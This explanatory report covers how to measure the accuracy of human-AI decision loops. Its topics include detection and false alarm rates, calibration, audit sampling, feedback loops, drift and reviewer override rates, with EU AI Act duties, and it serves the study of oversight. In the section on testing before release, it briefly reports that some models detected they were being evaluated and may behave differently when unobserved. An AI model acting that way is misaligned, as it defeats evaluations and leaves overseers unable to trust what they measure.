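# Monitoring decisions made jointly by people and AI: performance metrics, escalation triggers and the switch to automated testing

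## What a human-AI decision system is and what can be measured in it

In a human-AI decision system, a model and at least one person both affect the decision on each case. For example, a hospital model scores patients for sepsis risk, and a clinician decides whom to examine. A coding agent proposes a command, and a programmer allows or refuses it. A shorter name for such a system is a decision loop, and the reviewer is the person who confirms, changes or rejects what the model proposes. Monitoring the loop means measuring, while people are using it, how often it gets cases wrong and where the errors arise.

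Putting a person in the loop, which organisations mostly do for safety, guarantees very little by itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and milder. Oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. In handover, a person takes over when the model fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, to the point where the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. A reviewer who takes over smoothly when the model crashes may still approve its mistakes during normal operation. The paper also warns of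 illusory oversight, in which an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to prevent it.

### Four forms of decision loop

In the simplest form, the model advises and a person decides. For example, a clinician receives a drafted reply to a patient's message and sends, edits or discards it. Because the person sees every case, the log can record both the model's proposal and the final decision for each one. The system saves labour only to the extent that reading a draft takes less work than writing one.

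A model can also sort the cases, so that people see only some of them. Alerts for deteriorating patients often work this way, with a clinician reviewing only the patients who score above a threshold. This saves far more labour than having people see every case, but the records then contain human judgements only for the cases the model picked. People influence the unseen cases by choosing the threshold, but the model alone decides each one.

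Agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. In a common arrangement, a person must approve each action before it happens, so the reviewer judges a single step, such as deleting a file, rather than a finished case. One task may need many approvals, and the harm from a mistaken approval may not show until several steps later.

Finally, the system can act on its own while people review exceptions. Some of these are cases the system escalates, meaning it sends them to a person because they crossed a threshold. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversational system that carries out routine outreach to patients, while clinical staff review selected conversations afterwards. Any error has already reached the patient by the time staff review the conversation, so the measurements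 should include the time to correction and the number of conversations that the system should have escalated but did not.

Poursoltan and colleagues, writing about hospitals, divide deployments a little differently, into silent, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and automated. Advising and approving both count as in-the-loop because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In an on-the-loop deployment, the person reviews it afterwards. A sorting model is in-the-loop for the cases it flags and, in effect, automated for the rest. Poursoltan and colleagues think that having a person review each output may remain the right arrangement for many uses in the long term, and they do not treat the categories as stages that every system should move through. Even an automated system leaves people to resolve the cases it escalates.

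### Testing before release and monitoring in use

A test before release shows how a model performed under prearranged conditions. Monitoring begins when the model handles live cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any measurement, continuous or not, made after a system enters "at least partial working operation". The paper gives several reasons why testing before release is not enough. Tests take place in controlled environments, unlike real use. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not.

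Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an outside validation of a sepsis model already in clinical use, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. That number is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. A clinician can notice one absurd score, but a general decline across thousands of patients is detectable only if someone tracks the model's results.

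Shadow mode, which Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, is a stage between testing and use. The model runs on live cases, and its outputs are logged but not shown to anyone who makes decisions. This can establish whether the model works on local patients, whether it works equally well across subgroups, and how many alerts it would raise in a day. Finding out whether anyone would be better off requires people to act on the outputs, and their actions can then affect the model's measured accuracy. If an alert leads a nurse to intervene and the patient does not deteriorate, the log records an incorrect prediction, so a useful model can appear to be getting worse.

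### The basic error rates, on an invented example

The claims desk and its numbers are invented for illustration. The desk handles 10,000 cases a week, of which 200 contain a serious error and 9,800 are sound. A model checks all 10,000 and flags some. Reviewers read only the flagged cases and uphold or dismiss each flag.

| | Serious error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
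| Model flags | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Reviewers uphold the flag | 162 | 49 | 211 |
| Reviewers dismiss the flag | 18 | 441 | 459 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

The detection rate, which doctors and statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of bad cases that a checker catches. The model catches 180 of 200, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the checker wrongly flags. The model flags 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Medical papers usually report the complement of this figure, 95%, and call it specificity. Each rate uses a single column of the table, so neither changes just because bad cases become more or less common.

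The share of flags that are correct does change. At the desk it is 180 of 670, or 27%. This tends to surprise people, since a model with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate sounds a good deal better than a model whose flags are right about a quarter of the time. Both descriptions fit the same model. The link between them is the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, which is 2% at the desk. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

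share of flags correct = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For the desk, the share of the model's flags that are correct is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. With the same model, that share would be 67% if 10% of cases contained an error, and 3.5% if only 0.2% did.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a checker gets right, is close to useless when bad cases are this rare. The model gets 510 cases wrong (20 misses and 490 false alarms), so it is 94.9% accurate. A model that never flagged anything would get only the 200 bad cases wrong and be 98% accurate.

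The reviewers uphold 162 of the 180 correct flags and dismiss 441 of the 490 wrong ones. Together, the model and reviewers catch 162 of the 200 errors, or 81%, and wrongly uphold flags on 49 of the 9,800 sound cases, or 0.5%. The override rate, the share of model outputs that reviewers change or reject, is 459 of the 670 flags they see, or 69%. The system works well despite this high rate, and 441 of the 459 dismissals are right, but a manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that the model was broken or the staff obstinate. The rate is hard to interpret because it depends on the model's mistakes, the reviewers' mistakes and the base rate of errors.

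Real screening programmes follow much the same pattern. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. The detection rate, 6.4 divided by the sum of the two, was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. That is lower than the claims desk's 5%, but the base rate is also lower, at about 8 in 1,000, so the figures imply that only about 30% of the women called back had cancer. Investigators could not calculate the detection rate until the cancers missed at screening had had time to appear.

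### The model, the reviewer, the pair and the checks

At the claims desk, the model, the reviewer, the two working together, and the checks that produce these numbers each have their own error rates. The model has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On flagged cases, the reviewers have a detection rate of 90% (162 of 180) and a false alarm rate of 10% (49 of 490). The reviewers' rates apply only to those cases, because the same people might do better or worse on files with no warning attached.

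In a sorting loop, the pair's detection and false alarm rates are the model's rates multiplied by the reviewers'. Detection is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The reviewers cannot raise the desk's detection rate above the model's 90%, because the model's 20 misses never reach them. They lower it by dismissing 18 real errors, but they also remove 441 false alarms, about 24 for each real error they dismiss. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The results differ in an advising loop, where the reviewer sees every case and can catch errors the model missed.

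The performance of a human-AI pair needs to be measured directly because it cannot be inferred from the model's performance alone. Sánchez therefore takes the clinician working with the system as the unit of analysis, and cites a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The trial shows that a pair can perform worse than the model alone, but it used written case descriptions and is the only one of its kind, so it provides little evidence of how large the gap would be in a clinic.

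The checks are the easiest of the four to forget. The desk's log contains 670 flags, 211 upheld and 459 dismissed, but not the table's first two columns. To fill those in, someone has to establish the ground truth, the best available answer to what the right decision was, which often arrives late or for only some cases. The usual method is an audit sample, in which the desk draws cases at random, including unflagged ones, and has someone check them carefully. But auditors make mistakes too. Suppose an auditor has a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 2%, far better than anyone else at the desk. In 10,000 cases, this auditor would report 196 real errors and another 196 that were not errors. The desk would then estimate its base rate at 3.9%, nearly twice the true rate.

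Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which generative models extracted hospital quality measures from records, a task that trained staff also did by hand. Where the two disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A hospital that treated its staff's answers as ground truth would have counted all those mistakes as the model's. Poursoltan and colleagues propose having someone adjudicate the disagreements. Agreement is no more reliable a guide, since a reviewer may change very little either because the model is good or because they aren't reading its output.

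Different people are usually responsible for these measurements. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. They place the radiologist who reads the flags in the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for model drift in the oversight layer. They divide oversight into real-time work, which can stop or correct a single output, and systemic work, which reviews totals over days or weeks and may lead to retraining the model or redesigning the job. A compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts.

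### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, numbered NIST AI 800-4, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. (The report puts the total at over 250, which is more than those figures add up to.) They also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and sorted the workshop remarks and the excerpts by theme. Six categories of monitoring emerged:

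- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service
- human factors, which covers how people and the system interact
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts, meaning wide effects downstream

At the claims desk, the model's error rates would come under functionality, and the reviewer and the pair would both come under human factors. One of the remarks that Rao and colleagues chose to illustrate human factors mentions "joint human-AI performance". Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and drew a wider range of complaints than the other categories. Complaints from the workshop and the literature included thin research on feedback loops between people and AI, a poor understanding of how users behave,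 and usage data that organisations collect but hardly use. Rao and colleagues write that this "could signal" relative neglect of human factors. They are right to be cautious, because counts of remarks and papers do not show how many organisations measure their reviewers.

The accuracy of the monitoring itself appears among the problems common to all six categories, not within any one of them. The main problem is a lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools. One attendee called recording the uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

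Another open question was how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the work, highlights it as one of five open questions. Human checking is expensive, and people may not keep up as a system spreads to more users. But an automated check, in which a program or model judges outputs in place of a person, needs good ground truth to show that its judgements are right, and practitioners complained that they had too little. One attendee asked for "the Goldilocks between automated testing and human red-teaming type approaches", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Rao and colleagues set out to document the gaps and do not answer the question. Their material also predates the agents of the past year and a half.

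### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some monitoring of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider, the company that develops the system, must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

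Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to believe the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page.

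None of the three articles gives a figure for a detection rate, a sample size or a threshold. Under Article 14, overseers should be aware of automation bias, but nobody is required to measure it. A claims desk could train its reviewers on automation bias, keep its logs for six months and still not know that it misses 38 errors a week.

None of these duties binds anyone in practice yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Both articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers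 of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The postponement does not mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so it has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plan, including an optional template for providers.

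## Measuring the model while it is in use

Most models in decision loops give each case a score, and a threshold turns the scores into flags. The figures that matter are therefore the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold in use. The area under the curve, on which the sepsis model did poorly, summarises all possible thresholds and depends only on how the model ranks cases. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 measures and recommend reporting the area, but they note that dividing every score by 100 would not change it, though even a patient at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold.

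Their worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its area under the curve was 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours (95%) and 164 of the 460 benign ones (36%). A surgeon deciding whether to rely on the flags needs those two rates, which can't be calculated from the area under the curve alone.

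### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% should turn out to be bad. The simplest check is to divide the observed number of bad cases by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's probabilities. The result should be about 1. For ADNEX it was 1.23. The probabilities added up to about 353, but 434 tumours were malignant, so the model was underestimating the risk.

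Errors can cancel out and leave a ratio of 1, for example when scores are too high for safe cases and too low for dangerous ones. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which groups cases by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out bad. The expected calibration error reduces the plot to one number, the average gap between those two values, weighted by group size. This number depends on how the analyst groups the cases and doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

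In a human-AI loop, poor calibration changes the effective threshold without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a hospital wants a doctor to see every patient with at least a 10% risk, so the model flags scores of 10% or more. If a score of 10% now corresponds to a real risk of 15%, patients with a real risk between 10% and 15% go unflagged.

### Errors by subgroup

The model's overall detection rate can stay high even when it misses many of the errors in one group of cases. Suppose a tenth of the claims desk's cases, with 20 of the 200 errors, come from a new branch whose forms the model reads poorly. The model catches only 10 of those 20 errors but still catches 90% of the other 180. The overall detection rate falls only from 90% to 86%, although the model misses half of the branch's errors.

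Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that averages can mask this kind of decline. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews of the field and found that the literature consistently recommends monitoring but has hardly standardised the methods, thresholds for action or fairness checks. Splitting the figures by group also makes them noisier. The branch produces only 20 errors a week, so its detection rate will vary by chance far more than the desk's.

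### Late and missing answers

All of these figures require ground truth, which often arrives too late to be of much use. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer reports it, and of a bad loan only months after lending the money. A company must wait for a period of inactivity before it can identify customers who cancel a subscription. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives all three examples.

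*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, accepts that hospitals cannot determine a model's detection and false alarm rates in real time. It suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report, which is available quickly. This is only a partial substitute, because if the radiologist saw the model's output before writing the report, some of the agreement reflects the model's influence and not its accuracy.

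The answers are also missing selectively. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and the claims desk examines only the files that the model flags. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. If the desk calculated the model's detection rate from reviewed files alone, it would get 100% even if the model had missed many errors, because the desk would never see the errors in unflagged files.

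### When a successful treatment looks like a false alarm

When staff act on a model's correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning counts as a mistake in the record. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success.

A hypothetical ward shows how large the distortion can be. Of its 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate unless treated. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 120 of the other 900. Staff treat all 200 flagged patients, none of whom they would otherwise have treated, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations.

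| | If nobody had acted | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged and did not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and did not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 67% |
| False alarm rate | 13% | 17% |
| Share of flags correct | 40% | 20% |

The model is equally good in both columns. If the treatment always worked, the recorded detection rate would be zero. A hospital that judged the model by these records alone might retrain it or switch it off while it was preventing 40 deteriorations.

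Measuring the model only on untreated patients can mislead, even though treatment has not altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that these patients are disproportionately the ones the model scored as low risk. On the invented ward, none of them were flagged, so their outcomes cannot show whether the flags are right.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, instead estimate how many patients would have deteriorated without the model. They multiply the effect of the treatment by the share of patients treated, before and after the model's introduction, and take the difference. On the ward, treatment prevents 40 deteriorations per 200 patients treated, and the share treated rises from 0 to 20%, so the model prevents deterioration in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all patients. The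 recorded rate is 6%, which means that the rate without the model would have been 10%. The corrected detection rate is then:

detection rate = 1 − (share of patients unflagged who deteriorated ÷ share who would have deteriorated without the model) = 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 80%

The share of unflagged patients who stay well, 97.5% on the ward, needs no correction as long as the model affects treatment only through its flags. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the recorded detection rate differed from its true value by about 40% when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figures stayed close to correct. But the correction requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Estimates from hospital records assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both who got treated and who recovered, which no test on those records can confirm.

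A model's predictions can also change outcomes in ways that make the model look more accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure, in a hospital that reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patients are denied the machine and die, and the next version of the model, trained on those deaths, predicts a 0% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while doing harm, and that a decline in how well it separates high-risk from low-risk patients may even be a sign of benefit. Steady accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a medical model is helping. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a preliminary check that intervenes on a set number of cases to establish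 whether predictions are affecting outcomes at all.

The claims desk is spared this problem, because correcting a faulty file does not alter the fact that it was faulty.

### Audit samples

The standard remedy for selective labels is an audit sample. The desk draws 300 files at random from the 9,330 that the model did not flag, and an auditor who cannot see the scores checks each one. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that a model clears without a radiologist. It describes incident reports as not enough, because people report so few problems with medical devices.

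Misses are hard to measure by sampling because they are rare. The 9,330 files contain 20 errors, so a sample of 300 contains 300 × 20 ÷ 9,330 = 0.64 on average, and about half of such samples contain none. A sample with no errors is only weak evidence that the miss rate is low. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate *u* compatible with such a sample satisfies (1 − *u*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *u* = 0.99%, or about 93 missed errors a week. The model's detection rate could then be as low as 180 ÷ (180 + 93), or 66%.

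Each audited file represents about 31 files, so the weekly estimate of misses can only be 0, 31, 62 and so on. These correspond to detection rates of 100%, 85% and 74%, so the estimated rate cannot equal the true rate of 90%.

Pooling ten weeks of audits narrows the estimate. If auditors find 6 errors in 3,000 files, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 41 misses a week, and the detection rate lies between 81% and 96%. But a sudden decline takes longer to show in pooled figures, which matters when the desk uses them to trigger an alarm.

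The auditor's mistakes can also outnumber the real errors. With a false alarm rate of 2%, an auditor would wrongly report about 6 errors in 300 files, compared with 0.64 real ones. The desk would then conclude that the model was missing about 200 errors a week, so someone else must confirm every error the auditor reports.

The desk can get more from the same 300 files by sampling unevenly. Misses probably cluster just below the threshold, so it makes sense to check more files there, provided that the desk records each file's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly:

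estimated missed errors = sum, over the errors found, of 1 ÷ (that file's chance of selection)

Suppose that 930 of the unflagged files score just below the threshold and contain 15 of the 20 misses, while the other 8,400 contain 5. The desk audits 100 of the files near the threshold and 200 of the others. Each miss found near the threshold counts as 9.3 misses, and each one found among the others counts as 42. On average the auditor now finds 1.7 misses instead of 0.64. The estimate still averages 20, and its standard error falls from about 25 misses to about 18.

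Shifting even more of the audit to near files finds more errors but makes the estimate of the total less precise. If the desk audits 200 near files and 100 others, the auditor finds 3.3 errors on average, but the standard error goes back up to about 22 because each error found among the low scorers now counts as 84.

The formula fails if some cases have no chance of selection, since no weight can make up for a kind of case that nobody examines. When past decisions rather than a random draw determined which cases have answers, analysts must also estimate each case's chance of having one. Ulichney and Coston (2026) do this in *Beyond the Training Distribution* for models about to move to a setting with a different mix of cases. In tests on intensive care records, their method tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only the missing answers or only the change in mix.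 It assumes that the recorded features explain which cases received an answer. If a clinician ordered a test because a patient looked unwell, and nobody recorded that, the estimate can be wrong.

### Shadow mode and withheld outputs

In shadow mode, staff don't see the model's scores, so they can't act on them and change the outcomes. The hospital freezes the model and the threshold, logs each score when staff would have seen it, and calculates the error rates and calibration once the outcomes are known. The results also provide a baseline for later comparison. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at the NIST workshops asked how to establish such a baseline.

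Outcomes take as long to arrive in shadow mode as in live use, and they may still be known for only a selected set of cases, because whoever decides cases in the meantime also determines which ones get examined. If an older model is already in use, its warnings alter the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the new one. Shadow mode also measures a model only before people start to rely on it. Once the model goes live, shadow mode can test only its successor.

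For a live model, the closest equivalent is to withhold its output for a few cases chosen at random. The model scores every patient on the invented ward, but staff don't see the result for one in ten. Of those 100 patients, about 10 deteriorate, and staff can see from the log afterwards that the model would have flagged about 8 of them. This gives a detection rate of about 80% without having to estimate the effect of treatment. Ten deteriorations are too few for a precise figure, so the ward would need many such groups to get one.

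Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding scores from some patients amounts to a permanent randomised trial, which becomes hard to defend once the model is part of standard care, because those patients may receive worse treatment. Withholding scores is easiest to justify early on, while nobody knows whether the model helps. It is also easier to justify if a clinician examines every patient anyway, or if mistakes are easy to correct later. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead, but such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

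### Input drift and loss of accuracy

Finding out the correct outcome for each case is slow and expensive, so many organisations monitor the model's inputs instead. Dolin and colleagues distinguish several ways data can change. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but a given kind of case is as likely to be bad as before. In label shift, bad cases become more or less common but look the same, as with flu in winter. In concept drift, the same inputs come to indicate a different outcome, for instance after a change in clinical practice.

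The usual measure of drift is a statistical test of whether a batch of recent inputs and a reference batch could have come from the same source. Dolin and colleagues distinguish this from a test of whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, and the two tests can give opposite results.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of drift without an overall loss of accuracy. The researchers ran a model for 14 diagnoses on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change with some delay, while the area under the curve, averaged over the diagnoses, hardly changed. That average may have hidden larger changes for individual diagnoses. When the researchers artificially changed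 the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures shifted by less than 3%, while scores for individual diagnoses were more sensitive.

Their drift tests were also erratic. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger a detection, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase, and the researchers could not explain why. When they raised the share of men, the tests never came close to a significant result with samples of 500 images, but with samples of 4,000 they reached one once the increase was 40%. Whether a drift alarm goes off therefore depends on how much data the hospital collects as well as how much its mix of patients has changed.

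By contrast, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to three separate changes the company had made. Anthropic published the update after investigating users' complaints for a month. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes were to the product around the model and did not affect the model's weights. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. A drift test on what users typed could not have found the cause, because it was in the product.

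In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it could not at first distinguish complaints about the decline from normal variation in user feedback. Its tests missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage Willison quotes in the blog post *Anthropic*.

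Input drift is still worth measuring because the results are available the same day and an organisation can use them to decide when to pay for an audit. It is a weak stand-in for accuracy, but Leest and colleagues note that engineers rely on it.

### Estimating accuracy with few or no labels

Several recent methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. One approach uses the model's confidence. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 900 should be right, and this estimate doesn't require checking them. But modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when one class is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the confidence separately for each class. At the claims desk, a single adjustment for all classes would mostly reflect the 98% of files that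 are sound. Even separate adjustments become misleading if concept drift changes what a given score means.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) explains that estimating accuracy without labels is not a well-defined problem if the new data may differ from the old in any way. So every method has to assume that something stayed fixed, usually one of the relationships that hold under covariate shift or label shift.

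Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers really do listen less. In another, a fault in joining two data tables sets the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, although they are listening as much as ever. The two scenarios look alike in the model's inputs. The researchers compared two methods of estimating the model's performance. Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones, and assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches current records to past ones and uses the past outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flags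 that are correct.

| What changed | Assuming no change in accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works well when its assumption holds. When it doesn't, or when both changes happen together, the estimate is worse than simply assuming that accuracy has not changed. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline for known kinds of fault and reproducing each one on old, labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments with simulated faults, but it depends on someone already monitoring the part that breaks.

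A small number of true answers removes much of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label a large number of cases and use a few true labels to correct its bias:

estimated error rate = true rate in the audited cases + *η* × (machine-labelled rate in the unaudited cases − machine-labelled rate in the audited cases)

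The weight *η* sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose this model reports missed errors in 1.6% of the desk's unaudited, unflagged files. In the 300 audited files it reports 5, and the auditor confirms only 1. With *η* = 1, the estimate is 0.33% + 1.6% − 1.67% = 0.27%, or about 25 missed errors a week. With *η* = 0, the estimate uses only the audit result of 0.33%, or about 31 missed errors a week.

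The estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is, if the audited cases are drawn at random from current ones and *η* is fixed beforehand. It is not necessarily more precise than an estimate from the audited cases alone. At the desk, the second model's mistakes in the audited files outnumber the real misses, so giving it full weight would add more noise than it removed. Zhang and colleagues therefore set *η* according to how closely the second model's labels have recently matched the true ones. The method does not help when true labels arrive late, because it needs some from the period being measured.

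The gains in their experiments were modest. In one, they gradually corrupted the images given to a classifier, using one true label and 15 machine labels at each step to monitor its errors. The classifier's error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method detected this at around step 760, compared with about 800 for true labels alone. A method with no true labels did not detect it. In a similar test on a language model answering questions, the combined method cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

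## Measuring the reviewer

The claims desk's ordinary log records how often reviewers override the model, how long they spend on each file, and how often two of them agree. Managers like these figures because they take almost no effort to collect, and nobody has to establish the correct decision first. But without the correct decision to compare against, the figures can't show whether a reviewer is right.

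### The override rate

The desk's reviewers dismiss 69% of the flags they see. The table shows how that rate and the desk's weekly results would change if the model got better or worse, or if the reviewers stopped reading a quarter of the flagged files.

| | Override rate | Real errors upheld | Sound files wrongly upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desk as it is | 69% | 162 | 49 |
| The model's false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2% | 52% | 162 | 20 |
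| Reviewers uphold a quarter of the flags unread | 51% | 167 | 159 |
| The model's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9% | 76% | 162 | 88 |
| Reviewers dismiss a quarter of the flags unread | 76% | 122 | 37 |

If the share of flags that reviewers dismiss falls to about 50%, the model may have improved, or reviewers may be accepting flags without checking them. If the share rises to 76%, reviewers may be coping well with a worse model, or they may be dismissing flags out of habit and letting another 40 real errors through each week.

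Hospitals have the same difficulty with medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that expert raters judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for alerts about drug interactions. A high override rate can therefore reflect either good or poor judgement.

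Doctors are often right to override alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, researchers reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher overall. But useless alerts can also do harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the few alerts that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports from a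 single point in time, so it can't establish that the extra alerts were the cause.

Regulators worry more about low override rates. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) believes the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, and proposes comparing the override rate with the error rate. This comparison identifies reviewers who never override anything, but it can miss those who override at random. At the desk, 73% of the flags are wrong and reviewers override 69%. Reviewers who dismissed 69% of flags at random would match the error rate just as closely, but would catch only 57 of the 180 real errors.

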